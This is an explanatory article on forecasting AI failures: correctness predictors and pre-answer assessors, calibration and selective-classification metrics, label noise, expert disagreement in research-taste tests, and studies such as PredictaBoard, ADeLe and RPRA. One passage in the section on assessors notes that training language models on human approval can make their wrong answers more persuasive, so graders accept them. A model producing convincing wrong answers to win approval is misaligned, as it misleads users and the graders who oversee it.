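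If labeled films are scarce, the engineers can divide them into five parts and train five copies of the program, each with a different part left out. They then run each copy on the part left out of its training and label its outputs correct or incorrect. This makes every film usable, but the labels describe the five copies, which differ slightly from the program in use. With language models, outsiders often can't find out which test questions were in the training data, and any that were will make the model look more reliable than it is.

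### When errors are rare

One of Han and Zhang's mentees correctly classified 96.98% of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and misclassified the other 302. Han and Zhang trained mentors on 70% of the images, which would include about 211 of the errors. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether training has worked, because a predictor that labeled every answer correct would be about 97% accurate without catching any errors.

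A common remedy is to give errors more weight in training, but this distorts the predicted probabilities. Suppose 1% of diagnoses are wrong and the engineers balance the training set so that half are. If the resulting predictor gives a diagnosis a score of *s*, the real odds that it is right are 99 × *s*/(1 − *s*). A score of 0.5 then means a 99% chance that it is right, and 0.1 means 92%. The engineers can correct the scores with this formula or recalibrate the predictor on films with the natural share of errors. Otherwise, a doctor who reads the 0.1 as a probability will reject a diagnosis that is very likely right.

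Another remedy is to cause errors deliberately. Han and Zhang made adversarial images, which are copies with small changes chosen to make the mentee err. In most of their attacks, no pixel changed by more than 1/255 of its range. Mentors trained on these images predicted the mentee's errors better than mentors trained on ordinary images or on blurred and noisy ones. The share of errors among adversarial images is also artificial, so the scores still need recalibrating.

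When errors are rare, a larger share of a predictor's flags are false alarms. Suppose a predictor flags 90% of wrong diagnoses and 5% of right ones. If 100 diagnoses in 10,000 are wrong, it flags 90 of those and 495 right ones, so only 15% of its flags are correct. If 2,000 are wrong, it flags 1,800 of those and 400 right ones, so 82% are correct. AUROC is the same in both cases because it compares right diagnoses with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

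For this reason, some researchers also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the predictor flags. Guessing gives an AUPR equal to the error rate. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning Using a Dirichlet Meta-Model*, Shen, Bu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a network's own confidence detects its mistakes. On handwritten digits, which networks seldom misread, AUROC was 0.967 and AUPR was 0.394. On photographs from 100 classes, a much harder task, AUROC fell to 0.868 but AUPR rose to 0.657.

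### Recalibration

A predictor can rank answers well and still give scores that are too high. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the log-odds of every score by one number, *T*, chosen to minimize log loss on the recalibration set. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. Logistic recalibration also adds a constant, so it can correct scores that are uniformly too high or too low. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any rising step function, but it needs more data.

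None of these methods moves a lower-scoring answer above a higher-scoring one, so they can't fix a predictor that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. When a base system chooses among more than two classes, rescaling its class probabilities can change how its answers rank by confidence, but the effect may be small. Chen and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their image classifier, and AUROC stayed essentially the same.

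### Why not just fix the error?

Some errors come from faults in the system, and others come from inputs that don't contain enough information. Practitioners often object that a predictable error is a bug, and that the effort of predicting it would be better spent on removing it, but this is only right for errors caused by faults in the system.

Suppose the X-ray program already gives the best possible answer for every film. Half the films are sharp and half are blurred, and the program is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 60% of the blurred ones, so its overall accuracy is 77.5%. Changing its answers on the blurred films would only lower that accuracy. A predictor that recognizes blurred films is still useful, because the hospital can accept the program's answers only on sharp films, with 95% accuracy, and take new X-rays of the other patients. The new films supply information that neither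 the program nor the predictor had.

Let *η*(*x*) be the probability of the most likely diagnosis given all the information in film *x*. Even an ideal program is wrong on a fraction 1 − *η*(*x*) of films like *x*. A correctness predictor for that program estimates *η*(*x*), and is more useful the more *η*(*x*) varies between films.

The objection holds when a different answer would have been right more often. If there are two possible diagnoses and the program is right about only 10% of patients with pacemakers, reversing its answer for those patients makes it right about 90%. With two diagnoses, any well-calibrated score below 0.5 indicates a fixable error of this kind. With ten, a score of 0.3 doesn't show that another diagnosis would be better, since each of the other nine may be even less likely. The objection also applies when the predictor does well because it has information the program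 lacks, such as the patient's age. Giving the program that information might prevent some of the errors.

Even then, the hospital may not own the program, or may have to wait months for a new version. In the meantime, a predictor can send the affected films to a radiologist. Fixing the program may also lower the predictor's AUROC, because the remaining errors are likely to be the ones that were hardest to predict.

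### Measuring a predictor on ten films

The table shows ten films in order of the predictor's score. The last column gives the error rate if the hospital accepts the diagnosis for that film and every film above it.

| Film | Score | Diagnosis | Errors among accepted films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| 4 | 0.85 | wrong | 1 of 4 (25%) |
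| 5 | 0.80 | right | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 6 | 0.75 | right | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 7 | 0.60 | right | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 8 | 0.55 | wrong | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 9 | 0.40 | right | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | 3 of 10 (30%) |

AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one right and one wrong diagnosis, in which the right one scores higher. A tie counts as half a pair. Here, seven right and three wrong diagnoses make 21 pairs. Three right diagnoses score above the wrong one for film 4, six above the one for film 8, and all seven above the one for film 10. That makes 16 pairs, so AUROC is 16/21 = 0.76.

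The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *z*)², so lower is better. Film 1 contributes 0.01² = 0.0001 and film 4 contributes 0.85² = 0.72. The average over all ten films is 0.170. A predictor that gave every film 0.7, the program's overall accuracy, would have a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The Brier score penalizes both poor ordering and poor calibration.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration alone. The films are grouped into bins by score, and ECE is the average gap between a bin's average score and its accuracy, weighted by the number of films in each bin. Films 1 to 5 have an average score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80. Films 6 to 10 have an average score of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.60. Both gaps are 0.10, so ECE is 0.10.

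ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. It is 0 with all ten films in one bin, because the average score and the accuracy are both 70%, but 0.32 with one film per bin. A predictor that gave every film a score of 0.7 would also have an ECE of 0, but it couldn't help anyone choose which films to recheck.

The last column of the table traces the curve of error against coverage. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines the error among accepted cases as

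*R* = E[*ℓ* · *a*] / E[*a*],

where *a* is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for a rejected one, *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over all cases. The denominator is the coverage. Averaging the ten error rates in the table gives 0.153, the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. A random order would give 0.30 on average, and the best possible order would give 0.065.

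A hospital usually wants to know how many films it can accept at an error rate it can tolerate. Here it can accept seven films (70% coverage) at a tolerance of 15%, and three (30%) at 10%. The figure at 10% is very unreliable, since even if the true error rate were 60%, there would be about a 6% chance that all three accepted diagnoses were right. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 accepted films with no errors.

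### What a good score can hide

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable. If the X-ray program got every film wrong, a predictor that scored every film 0 would have a Brier score and an ECE of 0. AUROC would be undefined because there would be no right answers. The hospital still couldn't accept any of the diagnoses unless it tolerated a 100% error rate.

The same problem arises in milder forms. If the program's accuracy is *p*, giving every film the score *p* produces a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. A low Brier score may therefore reflect the program's accuracy more than the predictor's skill. One correction is to divide the predictor's Brier score by this baseline and subtract the result from 1. For the ten films, that gives 1 − 0.170/0.21 = 0.19, so the predictor removes about a fifth of the baseline error.

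Researchers often use AURC to judge the program and the predictor together. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) uses it for systems that outline organs and tumors, because it was the only measure considered that reflects both the quality of the outlines and the ordering of the scores. But AURC gives great weight to errors at the top of the list. With ten films, moving an error from second place to first adds 0.1 to AURC, while moving one from ninth place to eighth adds only 0.0125.

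In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024), Traub and colleagues proposed a replacement, AUGRC, which counts accepted errors as a share of all films instead of a share of accepted films. Each place that an error moves then matters equally. AUGRC is also a simple function of two familiar quantities:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *p*(1 − *p*) + ½(1 − *p*)².

For the ten films, AUGRC is 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095. For a program that is always wrong, the first term is zero and AUGRC is 0.5, the worst possible value.

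AUROC depends on how varied the test cases are, as well as on the predictor. In the film example, a predictor that gives every sharp film 0.95 and every blurred film 0.60 is the best possible, since nothing in the films predicts the errors within either group. Its AUROC is 0.75, but on sharp films alone it would be 0.5, the same as guessing. If the hospital replaced the blurred films with blank ones, which the program always gets wrong, AUROC would rise to 0.98, although blank films are easy to spot. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.9 on one test set may therefore be worse than a predictor with 0.7 on another.

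### Mistakes in the labels

The predictor learns from reference diagnoses, some of which are wrong. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and the radiologists are wrong about a random share *ε* of films. If the program is right with probability *c*, the predictor learns the probability that it matches the radiologists, which is *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)*c*. At *ε* = 5%, a true probability of 0.98 becomes 0.93 and a true probability of 0.10 becomes 0.14. The ranking of films by probability doesn't change, and anyone who knows *ε* can reverse the formula to recover *c*.

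A predictor can still rank outputs well by how likely they are to be correct when some of its training labels are randomly wrong. Chen and colleagues gave 30% of their images random wrong labels before training. Their best predictor still had an AUROC of 0.88 on clean test labels, compared with 0.91 without the wrong labels, although the noise also made the base model worse.

Mistakes in the test labels can do more damage to the measured result. In the earlier example, where the program was right on 90% of films and the radiologists were wrong on 5%, even a flawless predictor would have a measured AUROC of only 0.84.

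Neither calculation applies if the radiologists and the program tend to miss the same faint signs of disease. The labels would then mark those misses as correct, the predictor would learn to score them highly, and a test using the same radiologists' labels would confirm the high scores.

### When experts disagree

Some outputs have no reference answer to check them against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. No measurement could settle this, so the labels had to come from researchers' opinions.

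Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. In the first round, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences held with strong confidence, but close to chance for the rest. Baig and colleagues then kept only strong-confidence preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

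These agreement rates limit what any test can show. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher picks it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 77% implies that *q* is 0.87, so a perfect judge would match the labels on 87% of pairs. Agreement of 53% implies that *q* is 0.62. In that case, the expected score would range from 50% for guessing to 62% for perfect judgment, and chance variation on 92 pairs is about 10 points either way.

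Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that a right answer exists. When Baig and colleagues analyzed the discussions, 17% of the disagreements came from one researcher misreading a proposal, which discussion can correct. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from weighting importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Labels from more researchers would measure that last kind of disagreement more precisely but wouldn't resolve it. The filtering also removes close calls, so the 92 pairs are a poor test of how well a model would judge close calls.

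The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs. No other model was clearly better than guessing, not even Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. Some failures had little to do with taste in research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies that it matched the label on only about four of the 18 pairs written for the same question. Hiding the question raised models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

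In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had been able to discuss their judgments. One of the paper's authors replied that extra reasoning time should serve the same purpose for a model, but agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Fable 5 did improve with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort.

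Results differ when an experiment can supply the label. *TasteVal* (2026), from P-Zero Research, gives models and human experts a fixed research problem and measures how much computation their experiments need to reach a given score. On its eight tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two results don't conflict, because designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals. A correctness predictor trained on outcomes like *TasteVal*'s would have much more reliable labels than one trained on opinions.

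*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognize unsound research plans. It derives labels for 1,099 real proposals from reviewers' assessments, and has experts judge 327 of them from the proposal alone. Comparing the two sets of judgments gives some idea of how much the labels depend on information missing from the proposal.

### How earlier predictors have held up

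The simplest correctness predictor requires no training. A neural network classifier usually ends with a softmax, a formula that turns its raw class scores into probabilities, and the highest of these can serve as a confidence score. Many learned predictors were attempts to improve on this score.

Chen and colleagues built an early meta-model that used probes at many layers of an image classifier. With clean training labels, it didn't improve on softmax confidence, whether or not the test included unfamiliar objects. It helped only in the experiment where 30% of the training labels were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.74 for softmax confidence. A meta-model that used only the classifier's final probabilities reached 0.80, so much of the gain came from the earlier layers.

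Shen and colleagues later compared this method with softmax confidence on three image collections, and softmax confidence had the higher AUROC on all of them. On the hardest, which has 100 classes, it scored 0.868 against 0.803 for this method. Their proposed replacement also reads several layers, but it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The distribution has one positive number *α* per class. The estimated probability of a class is its *α* divided by the sum of all the *α* values, and a larger sum indicates more evidence. For a two-class problem, *α* values of 1 and 1 give the same 50% estimate as values of 50 and 50, but the first pair indicates almost no evidence, while the second indicates fairly strong evidence that the classes are equally likely.

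The extra information helped most in recognizing unfamiliar images. For a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, the sum of the *α* values distinguished those photographs from pictures of house numbers with an AUROC that rounded to 1.00, compared with 0.86 for softmax confidence. In detecting mistakes on familiar images, the Dirichlet model had about the same AUROC as softmax confidence and a somewhat higher AUPR. The comparison on mistakes is inexact because the Dirichlet model makes its own classifications, and Shen and colleagues tested its scores against its own mistakes.

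This pattern fits what Jaeger and colleagues found in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). Separate research communities had worked on detecting misclassified images, detecting unfamiliar images and deciding when to withhold an answer, each with its own tests. Jaeger and colleagues compared their methods on the common goal of catching a classifier's failures, under several realistic kinds of distribution shift. None of the prevalent methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range. A method could excel at spotting unfamiliar images but be mediocre at finding mistakes on familiar ones, which users also need to catch.

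That study evaluated methods by AURC, which Traub and colleagues later designed AUGRC to replace. But its baseline, softmax confidence, is still in use. The 2026 chest X-ray study compares its predictors with the classifier's margin, which plays the same role when there are only two possible outputs.

Language models also made it possible to ask the system itself whether it is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied two such estimates. For P(True), they used the model as an answer checker for itself by showing it one of its own answers, asking whether the answer was true, and taking the probability it gave to "True". For P(IK), short for "I know", they used the model as an assessor by training it to predict from the question alone how likely it was to answer correctly.

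P(True) worked better when the model first saw several other answers it had given to the same question. P(IK) partly generalized to kinds of questions absent from its training, but it was poorly calibrated on them. Later work, including *Generalized Correctness Models*, trains one predictor on the records of several language models and tests whether a model has any advantage in judging its own answers.

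Softmax confidence is also a less natural baseline for language models than for image classifiers. A language model produces a probability for each token, and a correct answer can have a low total probability because there are many ways to phrase it. Some providers don't release these probabilities, so their customers have to rely on confidence estimates the model is prompted to write, on how much its answers vary across repeated queries, or on a separately trained predictor.

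## Predicting success before the system answers

An assessor estimates how likely a system is to succeed at a problem without seeing the system's answer. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write this estimate as R̂(*r* | π, μ), where π is a profile of the system and μ is a description of the problem. For a language model, π could be its size or its past test results, and μ could be the text of a question. An operator can compare estimates across questions to decide which ones a system should not be given, or across systems to choose one for a particular question.

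People are bad at making these estimates unaided. In an online challenge that Nicholas Carlini ran in 2024, participants did only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly (cited in Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025, *PredictaBoard*).

### What a predictor gains and loses by not seeing the answer

An assessor can save the cost of running the system on problems where it would fail. If an assessor costs 1% as much to run as a language model and rejects 20% of the questions, it cuts the total cost by 19%, although the model would have answered some of the rejected questions correctly.

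A persuasive answer also can't mislead an assessor directly, because the assessor never sees it. Training language models on human approval can make their wrong answers more convincing, which is one reason entrants to PredictaBoard, a public test of assessors, can't use the answers. But the assessor's training labels come from graders who did see the answers. If the graders accepted persuasive mistakes, the assessor will learn to predict success on the questions that produce them.

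An assessor's disadvantage is that it gives the same score to every answer to a question. Suppose a language model is right in 70% of its attempts at a problem. Before the model answers, the best estimate of its chance of being right is 0.7, but afterward a reader may notice that it miscopied a number or stopped halfway. Even if the model always gives the same answer, predicting whether it will be right may be as hard as solving the problem, while checking the answer may be easy.

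### Two early assessors

Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022), in *Reject Before You Run*, tested whether a small model could predict the failures of a language model thousands of times more expensive to build. The language models had to reformat spreadsheet entries such as dates, phone numbers and email addresses after seeing up to ten worked examples. They included four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. An output counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

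The assessor was a random forest of 100 decision trees. Its inputs included the size of the language model, the number of worked examples, and 54 yes-or-no features of each entry, such as whether it contained an @ sign. Zhou and colleagues trained it on 194,000 results and tested it on 38,000 others. They put all the language models' results for an entry in the same set, so that the assessor couldn't learn about a test entry from another model's result.

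For the GPT-3 models, the assessor had an AUROC of 0.916. The probability GPT-3 assigned to its own output did slightly better, at 0.929, but is available only after running GPT-3. The assessor's probabilities were less well calibrated, which contributed to its worse Brier score of 0.135, compared with 0.110 for GPT-3's.

Part of the assessor's success may have come from having the number of worked examples as an input. The largest GPT-3 model was right 56% of the time with one example and almost 90% with ten. An assessor could therefore rank many of the outputs correctly without any information about the individual entries.

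Its description of the language models, by size and type, was also hard to extend to new ones, since many companies don't publish those details. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, described each model by its behavior instead:

1. Collect the results of existing models on a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Pick a small reference set from these questions.
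3. Write each model's results on the reference set as a list of ones and zeros.
4. Train one classifier on all combinations of a model and a question. Its inputs are the model's list and an embedding of the question, which is a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar texts. Its target is whether the model answered the question correctly.
5. Run a new model on the reference set only. Give the classifier the resulting list together with the embedding of any new question.

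If a new model gets the reference questions on arithmetic right and those on law wrong, the classifier can predict the same pattern on other questions. A plain logistic regression on the two lists couldn't learn this. It would add one number for the model to another for the question, so it would rank the questions in the same order for every model. The classifier therefore has to let a question's effect on the prediction depend on the model's results.

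The researchers tested the method on two collections of results, one covering 30 language models and the other covering OpenAI's models up to a January 2024 version of GPT-4. On familiar kinds of questions, it predicted success about as well as assessors trained separately for each model, which need results on many more questions. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate selection methods they tried. But all the assessors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The researchers took this as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict, though the cause could also be that embeddings poorly capture what makes a question hard.

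### Many models on one exam

PredictaBoard is a larger test of assessors that use embeddings. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues took the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on many subjects with up to ten answer choices each. For each model they trained 12 assessors, one for each combination of four kinds of embedding and three kinds of classifier, for a total of 492 model-assessor pairs.

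Most of the pairs performed close to guessing. Only a few were noticeably better, with AUROCs near 0.7, and no kind of embedding was consistently best. Small language models trained to predict success directly from the question text did worse than the simple classifiers.

They then measured coverage at several limits on the error rate. The best pairs did well at a limit of 20%, which isn't surprising because the best language model was right 75% of the time without an assessor. Coverage dropped sharply at limits of 10% and 5%, and was close to zero for all assessors at stricter limits.

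An assessor with an AUROC of 0.7 can filter out some bad answers, but it can't identify many that are almost certainly good. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. If users allow up to 20% of the answers they accept to be wrong, they can accept about 82% of all answers. At a limit of 10% they can accept only 24%, and at 5% only 3%.

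The results were weaker on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks that the assessors hadn't trained on. The pairs that did best on MMLU-Pro weren't the best on BIG-Bench Hard, so a good result on one benchmark was an unreliable guide to which assessor to use on another.

### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026, replaces embeddings with ratings of how demanding each question is. Its method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), uses 18 scoring rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

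Each rubric has levels from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three example questions per level. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer questions at each additional level. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. A separate score, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, such as 75% for a question with four choices.

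The researchers collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks (standard test collections) and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every question on all 18 scales. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample by hand and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

They then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale. For example, to measure how well Meta's Llama 3.1 405B knows natural science, they kept only the 3,785 questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for that knowledge. They calculated the share of right answers at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, so the model's ability was 4.3. The model should get about half of the questions at that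 level right, and more of the easier ones.

Ability depends less on the choice of test questions than average accuracy does. Llama answered 62% of those 3,785 questions correctly. Including hundreds of copies of each level-5 question would have lowered this to below 40%, but would not have changed the share of right answers at each level or the ability.

Ability estimates above 5 are less certain because they partly reflect an assumption. The rubrics don't distinguish levels beyond 5, so the researchers assumed that every model's success rate falls to zero at level 20 and gave that point half the total weight when fitting the curve.

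### A task's demands against a model's abilities

The preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* gives a simplified example in which a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The table labels these numbers. The task could be a logic puzzle in which the solver is told how five groups overlap and must work out how the first is related to the last. The last column is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *d*)), where *a* is the ability and *d* is the demand.

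| | Model's ability | Task's demand | Chance of meeting the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 0 | 73% |
| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Verbal comprehension | 4 | 1 | 95% |
| Understanding other minds | 2 | 0 | 88% |

The model will probably fail because its logical reasoning is two levels below the puzzle's demand of 4, and reading well won't make up for that. The profile also shows why the model would fail, which an embedding doesn't. If the logical demand were 1, the model would have a 73% chance of meeting it.

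Combining the four chances into one prediction is harder. The researchers tried several kinds of average. For this task, the ordinary average is 67% and the geometric mean is 52%. But if the puzzle can't be solved without logic, the true chance is at most 12%. An average understates a single serious weakness, and would understate it even more with all 18 scales.

The formula still ranks questions fairly well, because a serious weakness lowers the average. At its best setting, which lies between the two kinds of mean, it had an AUROC of 0.757 without a trained classifier. Its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.106.

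### How well the demands predict success

To improve the predictions, the researchers trained a separate random forest for each language model. Each forest used a question's 18 demands and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model would answer correctly. A forest can learn that a model nearly always fails above a certain level of logical demand, however easy the question is in other ways.

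They compared it with two assessors that read the question's text. One was a random forest given the average embedding of the question's words. The other was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives average AUROCs, weighted toward the more accurate language models. The first row comes from the *Nature* version and the others from the preprint, where the first row's figures differed by at most 0.001.

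| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on demands | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Random forest on word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the demands ranked answers no better than fine-tuning did, but they gave better calibrated probabilities, with an error of 0.01 against 0.04. They ranked answers better when the researchers held out whole tasks or benchmarks from training. The word embeddings still had some value on new tasks but were useless on new benchmarks. Their AUROC for GPT-4o on new benchmarks was 0.398, so wrong answers usually got higher scores than right ones.

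Training the forest took four seconds per language model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model, but the four seconds don't include the ratings. Each new question needs 18 ratings, and GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before giving each one. For a short question, this can cost more than asking a language model for the answer, which removes one of the main reasons to use an assessor. The ratings are more economical when people reuse them for many models or when the system is expensive to run.

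Versions that needed less computation also worked. A forest using only the six most informative inputs had an AUROC of 0.742 on new benchmarks, almost as good as with all 19. With ratings from Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.714.

Of the models tested, GPT-4o was the one whose success was easiest to predict, and its role as the rater does not explain this. Its ratings might have reflected its own difficulties with a question, but it was still the most predictable when the researchers repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company. The AUROC for predicting its success was 0.876 with DeepSeek-V3's ratings and 0.882 with its own.

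A much simpler method poses a more serious challenge to the 18 rubrics. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5, and trained a forest on that single number. Its AUROC was only 0.729 on familiar tasks, but it hardly fell on new ones. On new benchmarks it was 0.699, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model's and 0.048 lower than with the full set of demands.

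The advantage of the rubrics on new benchmarks also depended on the type of language model. For GPT-4o, the full demands scored 0.826 and the single rating 0.733. But for the six reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, the full demands averaged 0.70 and the single rating 0.69, and the single rating scored higher for two of them.

This matters because reasoning models have since become the norm, and the models in the study are now old. The newest are small versions of DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025, and GPT-4o dates from May 2024. The most accurate, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of the questions correctly. Current models are much stronger, so an assessor would have fewer errors to learn from. The researchers propose adding harder questions and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, and both would be needed before the method could be used on the best models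 of late 2026.

### Why the scores are higher than PredictaBoard's

Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, raising the AUROC from 0.7 to 0.84 would increase coverage at a 5% error limit from 3% to 39%. The higher AUROC may not be due to the demand ratings, because the two studies also used very different questions.

PredictaBoard trained and tested its assessors on a single exam, while ADeLe's questions come from 20 benchmarks and range from simple date arithmetic to competition mathematics. Mixing easy and hard questions can produce a high AUROC by itself, as with the sharp and blurred X-rays. If a model gets 95% of an easy half right and 40% of a hard half, an assessor that knows only which half each question is in has an AUROC of 0.81.

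The comparison with word embeddings supports this explanation. PredictaBoard's assessors used embeddings, including newer and more sophisticated ones from OpenAI, but seldom came near 0.7. On ADeLe's familiar tasks, simple averages of word embeddings reached 0.805. Most of the difference between the studies therefore appears even when assessors don't use demand ratings. Fine-tuned language models also did badly in PredictaBoard but matched the best assessor on ADeLe's familiar tasks.

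The results on new benchmarks would also be expected if the embeddings mainly identified which benchmark each question came from. A question's vocabulary can reveal that it belongs to a benchmark on which the model usually fails. This information helps the predictor on benchmarks in its training data but is useless or misleading on others.

Even the form of a question helped a lot in predicting success. A forest that used only a question's unusualness, length and unguessability, with no ratings of the reasoning or knowledge involved, had an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks.

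The mixture can't be the whole explanation, because the demand ratings kept an AUROC of 0.747 on new benchmarks, where the embeddings lost their predictive value. The ratings must describe something that carries over, but it may mainly be that some benchmarks are harder than others. That would be less help to someone whose questions all come from one source. Calculating AUROC separately within each new benchmark would be a better test for that person. The two studies also tested different sets of language models, so a fair comparison would run both kinds of assessor on the same models and the same exam.

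The higher figure is still valid. A company whose chatbot also receives a mixture of trivial and very hard questions would benefit from telling them apart. But a hospital that wants to know which of 1,000 similar cases its system will get wrong should expect results closer to PredictaBoard's.

### Predicting a judge's grade

Many requests, such as writing an explanation or a piece of code, have no single right answer to compare with the output. Developers often have another language model grade the output, but only after the system has done the work. *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the grade before answering. A small model on a phone could then answer the requests for which it predicted a high grade and pass the rest to a larger model.

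They tested 11 models, with 0.9 billion to 120 billion parameters, on five collections of questions covering medicine, factual knowledge, competition mathematics, scientific programming and general exams. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded each answer "great", "ok" or "bad", using reference answers where they existed. It graded all the models' answers to a question together, because it distinguished less between the models when it graded each answer alone.

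Without help, the smaller models usually predicted their grades no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Reasoning models were often better, but accuracy varied widely between the collections. Ashley and colleagues then tried adding a "report card" to the prompt, which gave the model's most common grade on each collection. They also tried fine-tuning the models on past questions and grades. Averaged across the collections, the report cards improved accuracy by up to 55% and fine-tuning by up to 52%, but they often didn't help on scientific programming.

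The report-card result has the same weakness as a high AUROC on a mixed set of questions. Suppose a small model is graded "bad" on 95% of competition mathematics problems. If it recognizes such problems and always repeats the grade on its report card, it will be right 95% of the time without identifying the 5% it can solve. That is enough to send all the mathematics to a larger model, but not to choose between two mathematics problems, and accuracy doesn't show whether the model can make that choice.

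These predictions also depend on the test conditions. Ashley and colleagues limited the reasoning models to 24,576 tokens, and some did badly on the mathematics because they ran out. A higher limit would have changed their grades. In the notation R̂(*r* | π, μ), the limit belongs in the profile π, along with the model itself. The result *r* also depends on the judge, so predicting "great" means predicting that Llama 3.3 70B would give the answer that grade. Repeating the experiment with GPT OSS 120B as the judge led to similar conclusions.

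### Forecasting whether an agent will finish a long task

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a job such as fixing a software project, and a failure can waste hours of work. Forecasts would be especially valuable for such jobs, but there is much less evidence about them. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues cite one 2024 case study by Bansal and colleagues, which found that people couldn't reliably anticipate an AI software engineer's failures. ADeLe rates how long a task would take a person, but it excludes tasks with lengthy outputs, which are hard to grade automatically.

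In long tasks, small differences in the reliability of each step produce large differences in the overall success rate. Suppose a job has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish about 90% of such jobs, but one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only about 37%. An assessor that can recognize the less reliable kinds of work could therefore make useful forecasts, although a small error in its estimate of per-step reliability could cause a large error in the forecast.

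But when the chance of finishing is 37%, some attempts at the same job will succeed and others will fail, and nothing known at the start can show which. If half the jobs are of each kind, even a perfect assessor would have an AUROC of only 0.79. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which improves their chances, but forecasting their success then also requires estimating how well they recover.

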